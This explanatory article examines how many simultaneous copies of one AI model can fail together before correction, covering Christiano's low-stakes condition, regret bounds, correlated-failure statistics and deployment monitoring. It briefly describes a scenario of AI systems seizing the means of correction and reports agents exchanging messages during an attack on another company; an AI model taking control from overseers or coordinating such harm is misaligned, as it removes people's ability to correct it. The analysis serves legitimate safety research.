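# Simultaneous failure of many copies of one AI model

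## What low-stakes AI deployment means and how many copies run at once

Simultaneous failure of many copies of one AI model happens when many running sessions of the model go wrong at about the same time, and the damage builds up before anyone can step in. This possibility matters because the people who deploy AI are constantly judging, usually without saying so, that the system's mistakes are small enough to fix afterwards.

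Suppose an AI assistant that manages household money moves its user's $50,000 of savings to another bank because of a false news item about the user's current bank. The user notices and moves the money back the same day. If 10,000 such assistants, each working for a different customer of that bank, read the same item and make the same transfer within an hour, the bank loses half a billion dollars in deposits. Banks keep only part of their deposits in cash and lend out or invest the rest, so a small bank would have to sell assets quickly at a loss, and customers without AI assistants would start to withdraw their money too. Moving one family's savings back would not help the bank at that point, even though no single assistant did anything that would have worried a sensible reviewer.

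### Copies, weights and corrections

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, a developer repeatedly feeds it examples, scores its outputs, and runs a program that adjusts the weights slightly towards outputs that score better. The developer then stores the weights in a file, which a data centre can load onto as many machines as it has.

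Each running session of a model is a copy, also called an "instance". Copies of one model have the same weights, and often the same standing instructions from whoever deployed them, but they may receive quite different inputs. For example, one copy might help a student with an essay while another edits a company's software. An agent is a copy that takes actions through other programs, such as sending email or running code, as well as producing text.

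A copy can keep notes, but its weights usually stay fixed while it works. Bad behaviour that comes from the weights is therefore present in every copy until the developer acts, and one repair reaches every copy. The developer can retrain the model by collecting records of what went wrong, adjusting the weights on that data and swapping in the new file, which can take days or longer. Rolling back a faulty model or instruction is quicker because the earlier version already exists. In an emergency, the developer can also shut the copies down.

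The correction window is the time from the first bad action until one of these means changes the copies' behaviour. It includes the time someone needs to notice the problem, which may well be the longest part. A correction changes only what the copies do next, so rolling back the 10,000 financial assistants would not return the bank's deposits.

### What "low-stakes" was for

The term "low-stakes" comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2021 called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Instead, we care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it.

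He meant the low-stakes assumption as a research tool. He defined alignment as an AI system trying to do what people want it to do, and he saw the problem as having roughly two parts. The first is to find a good training signal, a way of scoring outputs that rewards the right thing. The second is to make sure that a model never does something disastrous on an input that its training did not prepare it for. Researchers who work on both at once tend to reject every idea, because a proposal that helps with one part fails on the other. Assuming low stakes lets them set the second part aside and work on the training signal alone.

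The model will eventually receive inputs unlike those it trained on, which researchers call distribution shift. It will behave badly for a while, until the developer trains it on the new cases and it adapts. Because each decision can do little harm, the total harm in the meantime is also small. The developer therefore doesn't have to foresee the tricky cases and can train on them as they occur. The main remaining difficulty is scoring the outputs correctly.

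That argument assumes that little harm is done before retraining takes effect, which depends on how many decisions are made in that time as well as on the stakes of each one. Christiano's formal version accounts for both by multiplying the most harm one decision can do (ρ) by the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect (k). His condition also covers more than one copy, since it requires that "all of the AI systems in the world" be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from humans.

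This is easy to miss because "any small number of decisions" sounds like a test to run on one assistant at a time. In the bank example, every transfer passes that test, but the deployment as a whole fails the low-stakes condition. Whether a deployment is low-stakes depends on its surroundings, so it can stop being low-stakes when a company adds copies, even if the model doesn't change.

Christiano thought a low-stakes deployment could still be unsafe. A society with enough safeguards to prevent any sudden large change could still deteriorate through many small steps, none of which humans understood. Simultaneous failure is abrupt, and his low-stakes condition rules out abrupt failures by assumption, so it matters a good deal whether real deployments meet that condition.

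Daniel Filan, who interviewed Christiano for the podcast AXRP, asked how a misaligned AI could be much worse than a really bad employee. Christiano accepted the comparison but asked him to imagine ten bad employees for every human. With 100 billion human-level AI systems and 10 billion people, he said, people might discover that things were going badly only after the systems had taken control of the means by which people could have handed the work to someone else. A more ordinary obstacle, he said, is that people may have no good way to opt out if there is no comparably efficient way to get the work done.

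This is a thought experiment about systems far more capable than the ones discussed below, and it offers no evidence that they would behave that way. It does illustrate that a correction window closes only if people still control the means of correction and are willing to use them. Dependence is an obstacle at much lower levels of capability too, since a company that has built its work around thousands of agents will hesitate to switch them all off on a suspicion.

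### How many copies run

The most direct count comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Soni's Reuters article on the post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated check screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000.

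If those 30,000 agents made all of the billion decisions, each made one roughly every 80 seconds, and together they made about 1.3 million an hour. The check would have blocked about 21,000 decisions over the month.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second monitoring system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. A check that runs before each action can in principle cut the correction window to seconds, which is a safeguard against mass failure if the check recognises the failure. If it doesn't, much depends on the slower review and on people noticing. A sudden surge of odd behaviour would presumably stand out more than one strange transcript, though this is a guess about a system built to watch for slow developments across several agents as well as immediate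 threats.

The figure of 30,000 is a minimum for Claude as a whole, since it leaves out Anthropic's other platforms and all of its customers. The number of copies of any one model on that platform may be lower, because the agents there may run different versions of Claude.

It is also probably out of date. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reported from the company's filing for its stock market listing that the value of its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. This value would also rise if the same agents did longer jobs or ran on a more expensive model, but growth this large probably required many more copies.

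Human attention has not kept pace with the number of copies running, and could not have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools that watch the agents for them. These figures come from a company that sells agents and uses them more heavily than almost any other, so they would mislead as a picture of ordinary firms, but they are about the best available evidence of how thinly human attention is spread when copies multiply.

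OpenAI's numbers are far larger and much harder to interpret. At a briefing on December 2, 2026, the company said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to a table of OpenAI's disclosures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). About 200 million of the users joined within two months this autumn, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

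But a weekly user is anyone who used the service at least once in seven days, and most of them aren't using it at any given moment. Estimating how many copies run at once therefore requires an assumption about how long people keep sessions open. If the average user kept a session open for ten minutes a week, about 1.2 million sessions would be open at an average moment, with more at busy hours. Ten minutes is a made-up figure, and the true one could easily be several times higher or lower. Those sessions may also run on more than one model.

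The more important change may be that events, and not only people, can now start a copy running. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, and in December it opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. A dot is always on. It watches the email and calendars that its user has connected, acts without waiting for a prompt, and has its own cloud computer for tasks on the web. People's habits spread ordinary chat sessions over the day, but many agents can react to the same event at once. If one paying customer in a hundred had a dot, there would be a million of them, and a message sent to all their users could start them all working within minutes of each other.

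OpenAI guards against at least one kind of harm here by having the user confirm every payment a dot makes. A rule like that would have stopped many of the transfers in the bank example, assuming the customers read what they were confirming. The rule covers payments, but dots can also, with permission, sign in to websites and act there.

### Common cause, cascade and four routes to a shared failure

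Reliability engineers distinguish two ways that many units can fail together. In a common-cause failure, one thing disables all the units without them affecting each other, as when a flood ruins every pump in a basement. In a cascade, the failure spreads from one unit to the next, as when one power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and those trip too.

Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. Forbidding copies to communicate will stop a cascade, but it would not have helped the bank, whose 10,000 assistants never communicated. A cascade takes time to spread, so an early warning can still save most of the units, whereas a common cause can reach all of them before the first warning. Real failures mix the two. In the bank example, a common cause made the assistants withdraw the money, and alarm then spread from customer to customer as a cascade.

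For copies of one model, there are four main routes by which a failure can become a shared one.

The most obvious cause of simultaneous failure is that many copies meet the same input or event, such as a particular date, a layout change on a popular website, or a false story that reaches every news feed. Researchers call the input or event a trigger if it makes a model misbehave when it otherwise would not. This can happen without any change to the model or any action by the company that day, so when the correction window opens, the company's records contain no recent change to suspect.

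Copies can also receive the same faulty update or instruction. An operator might introduce an error into the system prompt, which every copy reads before it deals with a user, or the developer might release defective weights. The fault then reaches all the copies as fast as the company's delivery system can distribute it. Rollback suits this kind of failure better than any other, because someone knows what changed and when, and the previous version worked.

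Shared training history is less visible. Every copy inherits whatever flaws training left in the weights, including flaws that no test has yet revealed. Rollback may not help much, because an earlier version of the model often went through much of the same training, so the developer may have to find the flaw and retrain. The danger is an event that brings out a shared flaw in all the copies at once. If the flaw instead shows up at random in one decision out of a million, the failures are spread over weeks and the company can learn from the early ones, which is the situation that Christiano's argument handles well.

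Only the fourth route, messages between copies, makes a cascade possible. One agent's output becomes another's input through a direct message, a shared folder, or code that the next agent reads and runs. Mistaken beliefs and plans can both spread this way. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during an attack on another company. Each extra copy can fail itself and can also pass on another copy's failure.

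A company that runs thousands of copies can rely on fixing mistakes afterwards only if it can tolerate everything those copies might do together before it corrects them. It can't determine this by inspecting a single copy. Whether a deployment's stakes should be judged by the combined decisions of all its copies depends on whether one cause can make a large share of them fail before anyone corrects them, and on how likely that is.

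## Theory: counting the decisions of all copies before retraining

The mathematical version of Christiano's low-stakes condition describes one long sequence of decisions and has no symbol for the number of copies making them. Thousands of copies working at once make those decisions thousands of times faster than a single copy would.

### The formal definition

In section 6 of his 2021 post, Christiano imagines an AI that receives inputs x[1], ..., x[T] and produces outputs y[1], ..., y[T], one for each input. An output can be anything the system decides to do, such as writing a sentence or a line of code, or making a bank transfer.

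He then defines U[t](y) as the expected utility, meaning the value averaged over possible outcomes, if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The stakes per decision, ρ, are the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs. This is the most expected utility that one bad decision can lose if the AI behaves as an aligned system would afterwards.

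The latency, k, is the delay before the system learns from a decision, counted in decisions. The developer can train the AI on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. If k is 100, training on decision 1 first affects decision 101, and the AI makes the 99 decisions in between without that training.

Christiano's goal is for the AI's total utility to come within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O means "up to some constant factor". Researchers call the shortfall "regret". Because √T grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, the allowed regret per decision shrinks over time. For example, four times as many decisions allow only twice the total regret, so the average halves.

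The argument for this bound splits the regret into one loss per decision. It starts with a run in which every decision is aligned, then replaces the decisions one at a time, in order, with what the AI actually did. The utility lost in these replacements adds up to the whole regret, and no single replacement loses more than ρ. If the training problem is convex (shaped like a bowl, so that every downhill path leads to the lowest point), standard results then give the bound.

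Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so for real language models the bound is an unproven goal, though Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect it to hold. He worked through only the case k = 1 and expected larger values of k to behave much the same.

Christiano considered the bound meaningful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

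### How copies enter the count

The steps in Christiano's sequence count decisions, not hours. If two copies each make a decision in the same minute, they use up two steps, and neither can learn from the other's result in time. The latency of a whole deployment is therefore the number of decisions that all its copies make within the correction window:

k = N × a × L

Here N is the number of copies, a is the number of actions each copy takes per hour, and L is the length of the correction window in hours. Christiano doesn't write this formula, but it follows from his definition. If the copies work at different speeds or receive the correction at different times, k is the sum of the decisions each copy makes before its correction arrives.

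Suppose 30,000 copies each take 20 actions an hour and the developer needs 72 hours to correct them. They make 43.2 million decisions in that time, while one copy would make 1,440. If each action can do at most $10 of harm, ρk is $432 million for the 30,000 copies and $14,400 for one.

The 72 hours and the $10 are made up, and later sections cover how long real corrections have taken. The other two numbers are fairly modest. Anthropic's internal platform also had about 30,000 agents, and they averaged about 45 decisions an hour each.

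A single copy would need about 247 years to make 43.2 million decisions, and the developer could correct it 30,000 times in that period. With 30,000 copies, the same number of decisions is made before the first correction.

The $432 million is an upper limit, which assumes that every copy does the most harmful thing it can, every time, for three days. The realistic loss depends on how many copies would fail together. The next section covers the probability of such joint failures.

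The formula also assumes that retraining fixes the problem. Christiano's k applies to a system that trains continually on accurately scored decisions. If the bad decisions aren't scored as bad, training on them won't help, and L keeps growing until a person notices.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what a developer would have to show before relying on this kind of correction. Their hypothetical developer evaluates every answer and action and retrains the model every k steps. The developer must also give evidence that it has an effective process for updating multiple copies of the model, since a copy that misses the update is still in its correction window.

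### What mathematicians know about delayed feedback

Learning from late results is an old problem in online learning, the study of systems that adjust to the result of each decision before making the next. Regret in this field usually means how much worse a system does than the best single strategy chosen in hindsight.

Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich, in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (2002), found the best method for a predictor that sees each result only after a fixed delay. As Joulani, György and Szepesvári explain in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), if each result arrives k decisions late, the method runs k separate predictors in rotation, so that each has the result of its last decision before its next turn. Predictor 1 takes decisions 1, k + 1, 2k + 1 and so on, and predictor 2 takes decisions 2, k + 2, 2k + 2.

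However, each predictor learns from only T/k results. If a predictor that gets its results without delay has regret proportional to ρ√T, each of the k predictors has regret proportional to ρ√(T/k), and their total regret is proportional to ρ√(kT). No method has a better worst case when the predictor learns afterwards how every option would have done, not only the one it chose.

Christiano's bound, ρk√T, is larger by a factor of √k, which is about 6,600 in the example. Both bounds are upper limits, so they don't conflict, and his is looser. The size of the gap matters a lot when a company adds copies.

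*Slow Learners are Fast* (Langford, Smola and Zinkevich, 2009) studies the setting closest to copies of a model, in which the delay comes from processors working in parallel. The processors share one set of weights. Each takes a different example, calculates how the weights should change, and waits its turn to apply the change. With n processors, n − 1 other updates go through after a processor sees an example and before its own update does. Copies of a deployed model are in the same position, except that each may take hundreds of actions before the weights change.

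Langford and colleagues also proved that the worst case can happen with any method. In their proof, the learner gets the same problem repeatedly, once for each step of the delay. It can't adjust until the repeats are over, so it makes the same mistake every time, even if it knows the repeats are coming. The repeated problem corresponds to a trigger that reaches every copy at once.

They didn't think inputs would usually be that repetitive, but they noted that emails and search terms do cluster around holidays, political events and times of day. Experiments in *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) showed that delay can quickly degrade learning when successive inputs resemble each other. Langford and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the examples so that similar ones are far apart. This is possible when training on stored data, but not in a live service, where customers need answers as events happen.

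If the inputs are independent draws from a source that never changes, delay does much less harm. Joulani and colleagues found that it then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. For a choice between two options, the total extra regret is at most about ρk, however long the system runs, because delay adds almost no regret once the system has learned which option is better.

Real deployments probably resemble the stable case on most days and the worst case on the day a trigger occurs, so ordinary days are a poor guide to how much harm a delay in retraining can do.

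Joulani and colleagues also allowed the delay to vary from one decision to the next. The largest number of decisions awaiting results at any one time mattered most. For a company with many copies, that number includes every copy's decisions across all customers.

### More copies and the average decision

Adding copies increases both k and T, because the extra copies make more decisions before a correction and overall. If the deployment runs for H hours, T = N × a × H. Dividing each bound by T gives the regret per decision, which the table shows for a one-year deployment with the same made-up figures as before. The calculation is derived from the published bounds but sets their unknown constant factors to 1, so the change in the dollar amounts from one copy to 30,000 matters more than the amounts themselves.

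| Bound on total regret | Regret per decision | One copy | 30,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's goal: ρk√T | ρL√(Na/H) | $34 | $5,960 |
| Worst case with delay: ρ√(kT) | ρ√(L/H) | $0.91 | $0.91 |
| Stable inputs, two options: ρ√T + ρk | ρ/√(NaH) + ρL/H | $0.11 | $0.08 |

Under Christiano's looser bound, the regret per decision grows with the square root of the number of copies. But both figures in that row exceed $10, the most that a decision can cost, so after a year the bound gives no information. It becomes informative only when T is larger than k², which with these numbers takes one copy about 12 years and 30,000 copies about 355,000 years. For a similar reason, Langford and colleagues' simplest bound requires T to be at least the square of the delay, which is easy to satisfy with a few processors but unrealistic with a fleet of agents.

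Under the tighter bound, the number of copies, N, cancels out. Extra copies increase experience and uncorrected decisions in the same proportion, so the average quality of decisions stays the same. If the inputs are stable, extra copies help slightly because the system learns from more examples.

A limit on the average does little to limit the worst three days, so it isn't a reason to ignore the number of copies. Because T is at least as large as k, ρ√(kT) is at least ρk, so the bound always allows a window in which every decision by every copy is as bad as possible. In the example, it allows 11 such windows in a year, out of about 122, whether there is one copy or 30,000.

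For one copy, such a window costs at most $14,400, and the copy's owner could afford all 11. For 30,000 copies, it costs up to $432 million. A loss that large in the first window would bankrupt a company with $200 million in reserves before it could benefit from the good average over the rest of the year.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) criticise average guarantees on similar grounds in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees learn by trying more or less everything, which assumes that every mistake is recoverable. They consider the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances for the individual rounds, so a good later round can't make up for a disaster.

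Extra copies add a lot of risk by that measure. If every decision had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, one copy would run a risk of about 1.4 in a million over 72 hours, and 30,000 copies would run a risk of about 4%. Plaut and colleagues proved that in general a learner must either keep asking a human mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also found an exception: if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the learner can eventually ask very rarely and still be safe.

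*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers total irreversible damage. Its standard is much stricter than Christiano's because total regret has to approach zero as the planned length of the run increases, whereas a √T bound lets it grow forever. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, also proved that if every input is far from anything the system has learned, the system cannot explore safely and even the weaker kind of guarantee is impossible. A sudden, unfamiliar event could put all the copies in roughly that position at once.

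### When the harm does not add up

The calculations so far have assumed that a bad action costs at most $10 whatever the other copies do. In the earlier bank example, the harm also depends on how many other copies fail. Suppose the bank can pay out $100 million at short notice, so 2,000 transfers of $50,000 exhaust its cash. Each wrong transfer does 1 unit of harm to the customer. Once 2,000 assistants have failed, the bank collapses, which does another 1,000,000 units of harm. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

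To apply Christiano's definition, put the decisions in order and charge each one for the difference it makes, given what has already happened and assuming that every later decision is aligned:

- The first failing assistant is charged 1. If the others all behave, its customer moves the money back and nothing else happens.
- The next 1,998 failing assistants are each charged 1 for the same reason.
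- The 2,000th is charged 1,000,001, because the bank is still standing if it behaves and collapses if it doesn't.
- Any assistant that fails after that is charged 1 again.

The charges for the first 2,000 add up to 1,002,000, which is the true loss. ρ has to cover the worst decision in any possible state of the world, so it is 1,000,001, even though each of these transfers would be recoverable if the other assistants behaved correctly.

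The 2,000th assistant did nothing worse than the others. If the transfers happen in the same second, their order is a bookkeeping choice, and a different order would put the large charge on a different assistant. No assistant could tell from its own situation whether its transfer was the fatal one.

A reviewer who tests one assistant while the rest behave normally will measure ρ as 1. Multiplying that by 2,000 failures gives an expected loss of 2,000 units, which is about 500 times too low. Using the correct ρ for all 10,000 assistants gives about 10 billion units, which is far too high because only one of them can be the 2,000th to fail. When harm has a threshold, it is more useful to calculate the total harm that all the decisions in one window could cause, which here is 1,010,000 units.

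Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. They ask the developer to show that, given the system's error rate, it can't take Z bad actions before its next reset. For the bank, Z is 2,000. One copy taking 20 actions an hour takes only 1,440 in 72 hours, so it can't reach Z even if every one is bad. If 30,000 copies working at that rate all had access to the same bank, one bad action in 21,600 would be enough to reach Z.

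Their own example is a research agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, after which the developer resets the centre. They warn that the argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, because errors could then accumulate across runs. They also consider that runs might coordinate without communicating, since the runs share the same underlying system. The bank's assistants can accumulate errors without coordinating, because their transfers all come out of the same pool of cash.

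The problem gets worse if the copies also react to each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members, models a fleet of agents in which each agent's likelihood of acting depends on what the others do. The total harm is then "a fixed point rather than a sum", meaning that it settles where the agents' reactions to each other are consistent. For example, if assistants withdraw money partly because others are doing so, 500 initial mistakes could grow to 2,000. The paper's numerical parameters are illustrative too, so it shows how such a system could behave but not whether real ones do.

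### Was the bank ever a low-stakes case?

A defender of Christiano's definition could reply that the bank example is not a counterexample, because the deployment was never low-stakes. The definition depends on the largest difference one decision can make, which here is 1,000,001, so the condition fails before anyone makes a mistake.

This is correct. The threshold is no counterexample to the mathematics, but it does count against testing one assistant at a time.

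The operator may not have the information needed to apply the definition correctly. With 1,999 assistants, the worst possible loss is 1,999 units, and the deployment is low-stakes by any reasonable standard. If one more customer signs up, the worst possible loss becomes 1,002,000 units. The operator would have to know how much cash the bank holds to notice the change.

The operator would also need to know about other companies' assistants. If two firms each run 1,500, each will find its own total safely below 2,000, but one false story that persuades both groups would still make the bank fail.

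Christiano's informal phrase, "any small number of decisions", is also ambiguous. Two thousand decisions out of 43.2 million is surely a small number, but 2,000 of the bank's 10,000 assistants is a fifth, and someone could reasonably think the phrase didn't cover that. The formal definition of ρ rules out both cases. It is safer to use where the two versions differ.

### Reducing each factor

The four factors N, a, L and ρ multiply each other, so halving any one of them halves ρk. To bring the $432 million down to about $1 million by changing only one, an operator would have to do one of the following:

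- run about 70 copies instead of 30,000;
- limit each copy to about one action a day;
- correct failures within ten minutes instead of three days;
- restrict each action so that it can do no more than about two cents of harm.

Smaller changes to all four factors reach the same target with less disruption. With 3,000 copies, 10 actions an hour, a six-hour correction window and a limit of $5 per action, ρk is $900,000.

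Running fewer or slower copies reduces useful work in proportion. Quicker correction avoids that loss, but it only prevents harm that hasn't happened yet. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and reversal can't work at all against irreversible harm, so only prevention can. Their proof largely assumes its conclusion, because it takes as a premise that a review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A check that runs before each action, like the one on Anthropic's internal platform, would presumably count as prevention, to the extent that it recognises bad actions.

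Joulani and colleagues' result about outstanding decisions suggests a more direct way to control k, though they don't propose it for this purpose. The operator can cap the number of actions whose results no person or program has checked yet. If all the copies have to pause whenever 1,000 actions are unchecked, k can't exceed 1,000, however many copies there are. The cap would slow the copies a great deal when checking is slow, and it doesn't help if the check can't recognise the failure.

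Smaller permissions can help more than proportionally when the harm has a threshold. Suppose the bank's 10,000 assistants may each move no more than $5,000 in any three days. If they all fail together, they withdraw $50 million, half of what the bank can pay. The limit is a tenth of what it was, but ρ falls from 1,000,001 to 1 or less, because no assistant's transfer can be the one that brings down the bank. This holds as long as there are fewer than 20,000 assistants.

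## Theory: the probability that many copies fail together

The $432 million loss in the earlier example is an upper limit. The chance of a loss near that size depends on how often a single copy fails and how strongly its failures are correlated with those of the other copies. Ordinary testing estimates how often a copy fails but provides little information about whether copies fail together.

As an invented example, suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing badly within one correction window. On average, 10 copies fail per window, however correlated their failures are.

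### Independent failures

If the copies fail independently, one failure makes the others no more likely. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With N copies and a failure probability of p, the variance is Np(1−p), which here is 9.99. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance, about 3.2.

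More than 99% of windows would have between 1 and 20 failures. The chance of 100 or more is less than 1 in 10⁶², so the company could safely ignore that possibility. If it hired enough staff to clean up after 20 failures, it would have too few in only about one window in 600.

### Adding a small correlation

The pairwise correlation, r, measures how far the copies' failures are from being independent. If one copy has failed, the chance that any other particular copy fails in the same window rises from p to p + r(1−p). With p = 0.1% and r = 0.01, it rises to about 1.1%. An engineer comparing two copies would hardly notice the correlation, because even when one has failed, the other is fine almost 99% of the time.

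But the variance of the total depends on every pair of copies:

variance = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

Suppose each of 10,000 copies fails with probability p = 0.001, and the failures of any two copies have correlation r. The variance of the number of failures is 10,000 × p(1−p) × (1 + 9,999r), where 9,999 is the number of other copies each copy can be paired with. With r = 0 the standard deviation is about 3.2. With r = 0.01 the variance is about 101 times as large, and the standard deviation is about 32. With r = 1 the standard deviation is about 316, and either every copy fails, with probability 0.001, or none does.

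Correlation also limits how precisely an operator can estimate p from a large fleet. With r = 0.01, the share of 10,000 copies that fail in one window estimates p only as precisely as the share of about 99 independent copies would. In general, N correlated copies are equivalent to N/[1 + (N−1)r] independent ones for this purpose, a number that can't exceed 1/r. Growing from 10,000 copies to a million would raise it from 99 to just under 100.

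The average is 10 failures per window in all of these cases, so measuring it, however precisely, can't distinguish a fleet that loses about 10 copies in every window from one that loses all 10,000 once in a thousand windows.

### A hidden state that all copies share

Copies' failures can be correlated without any contact between the copies. Suppose that in each window a common cause, such as a false news story or a faulty instruction, is present with probability q. When it is present, each copy fails independently with probability c, and otherwise no copy fails.

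The average failure rate is p = qc, and two given copies both fail with probability qc². If they were independent, that would be p². Subtracting p² and dividing by p(1−p), the variance of a single copy's outcome, gives the correlation:

r = (c − p)/(1 − p)

When failures are rare, r is close to c, so in this model r is roughly the share of copies that fail when the cause is present. For r = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the cause is present in about 9% of windows and makes about 110 of the 10,000 copies fail. For r = 1 and the same p, it is present in 0.1% of windows and makes all of them fail.

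Copies with identical weights can react differently to the same false story, so c can be well below 1. The rest of their input differs, and the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates.

Anyone who knew whether the cause was present could treat the copies as independent again, using the failure rate for that case. Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that extends this reasoning well beyond two states. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes that are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Copies are exchangeable to an operator who has no reason to think that copy 17 is likelier to fail than copy 4,000. The probabilities are then the same as if one failure rate were drawn at random for the whole window and each copy failed independently at that rate.

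The theorem strictly requires infinitely many copies, but it is a good approximation for a fleet that the company could have made much larger. It doesn't apply directly if half the copies handle payroll and half write advertisements, since an operator would have reason to expect the two halves to fail at different rates. The copies within each half might still be exchangeable.

### The same correlation with a different worst case

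De Finetti's theorem leaves open how the hidden rate varies, and r doesn't settle that either. One common choice is the beta-binomial model, in which the hidden rate can take any value between 0 and 1 and follows a flexible curve called the beta distribution. Two numbers fix the curve:

a = p(1/r − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/r − 1)

The chance of exactly k failures is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N, times B(k + a, N − k + b)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function. For p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, a is 0.099 and b is 98.901, so the hidden rate is almost zero in most windows but reaches several percent in a few.

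Another choice is the common-shock model, in which each window has a small probability s of an event that makes every copy fail. In all other windows, the copies fail independently. In this model r is approximately s/p, so r = 0.01 corresponds to a shock about once in 100,000 windows.

The table compares these models for 10,000 copies with an average failure rate of 0.001.

| Model | r | Standard deviation | No failures | 100 or more | 5,000 or more |
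|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 3.2 | 1 in 22,000 | under 1 in 10⁶² | practically never |
| Cause present or absent | 0.01 | 32 | 91% | 7.6% | practically never |
| Beta-binomial | 0.01 | 32 | 63% | 2.5% | under 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Common shock | 0.01 | 32 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All or none | 1 | 316 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The three middle rows have the same average, correlation and standard deviation, but their chances of 100 or more failures differ by a factor of more than 7,000. The common-shock fleet is by far the least likely to have a moderately bad window, but it is the only one of the three that could realistically lose half its copies. An operator who knows r but not the shape of the distribution can't tell which of these fleets it is running.

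A higher correlation can make some kinds of bad window less likely. A window with 100 or more failures is less likely with r = 1 than in the beta-binomial model with r = 0.01, because the same average of 10 failures comes in fewer, larger events.

If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm is the same in all five rows. But in the earlier bank example, each wrong transfer did 1 unit of harm, and the bank's collapse after 2,000 of them did another million. With 10,000 assistants, independent failures would do about 10 units of harm per window on average. All-or-none failures would do 1,010, because once in a thousand windows all the assistants fail and the bank collapses. The common-shock fleet would average about 20 units, while the fleets in the other two rows with r = 0.01 would average about 10, because they almost never have 2,000 failures in one window.

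Cascades can produce the same statistics as a common cause. Suppose the copies act one after another and each failure makes the next more likely. If i of the first j copies have failed, the next one fails with probability (0.099 + i)/(99 + j). The first copy's chance is 0.1%, and if it fails, the second copy's chance is 1.1%. This process is Pólya's urn, and the total number of failures follows exactly the beta-binomial distribution in the table. So an operator can't tell from the totals alone whether the copies passed on a mistake or all met the same event, and needs records of what each copy read and when.

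### What nuclear engineers measured

Nuclear power plants install several pumps or generators where one would be enough, so their engineers have had to deal with the problem of backups failing together for decades. Two pumps that each fail to start once in a thousand attempts would both fail once in a million if their failures were independent. If the same maintenance error can disable both, they fail together far more often.

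The beta-factor model, the simplest correction, splits a unit's failure probability into a shared part, βp, and a part of its own, (1−β)p. The shared part disables every unit in the group. For a group of m units, the probability that all fail is approximately

βp + [(1−β)p]ᵐ

This is the common-shock model again. When failures are rare, β is close to r.

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, reviewed the estimates that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The estimates use a more detailed model, which gives the share of failure events in which exactly one unit fails, exactly two fail, and so on. In groups of two, both units failed in 1.75% of failure events between 1995 and 2005. A given unit is involved in half the single failures and all the double ones, so β is about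 3.4%. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand attempts would fail together about once in 28,000 attempts, roughly 35 times as often as if their failures were independent.

The estimate was 4.7% in the data for 1980 to 1995 and has since dropped, with estimates for other periods falling between the two. Part of the drop may come from a change of method, since the later calculation separately handled events in which a whole group failed. Ma and colleagues think the reason for the change was probably a concern that the older way of transferring data between groups of different sizes had been adding too many of these events.

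The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in a group, which seems less accurate as groups get larger. In groups of two, 25 of the 80 shared-cause events in the 1995–2005 data were complete, meaning that all the units failed at the same time from the same cause. In groups of 16, only 1 of 44 events was complete. The others were incomplete, for instance because some units only lost performance.

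That may be less reassuring for large fleets than it seems. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to the share of complete failures across all group sizes, and it predicted about 0.014 complete failures in groups of 16, where there was one. A single event is weak evidence, and the curve also fit poorly for pairs, predicting about 18 complete failures when there were 25. But underestimating the worst case in the largest groups is a worrying error when someone extrapolates from 16 pumps to 10,000 copies.

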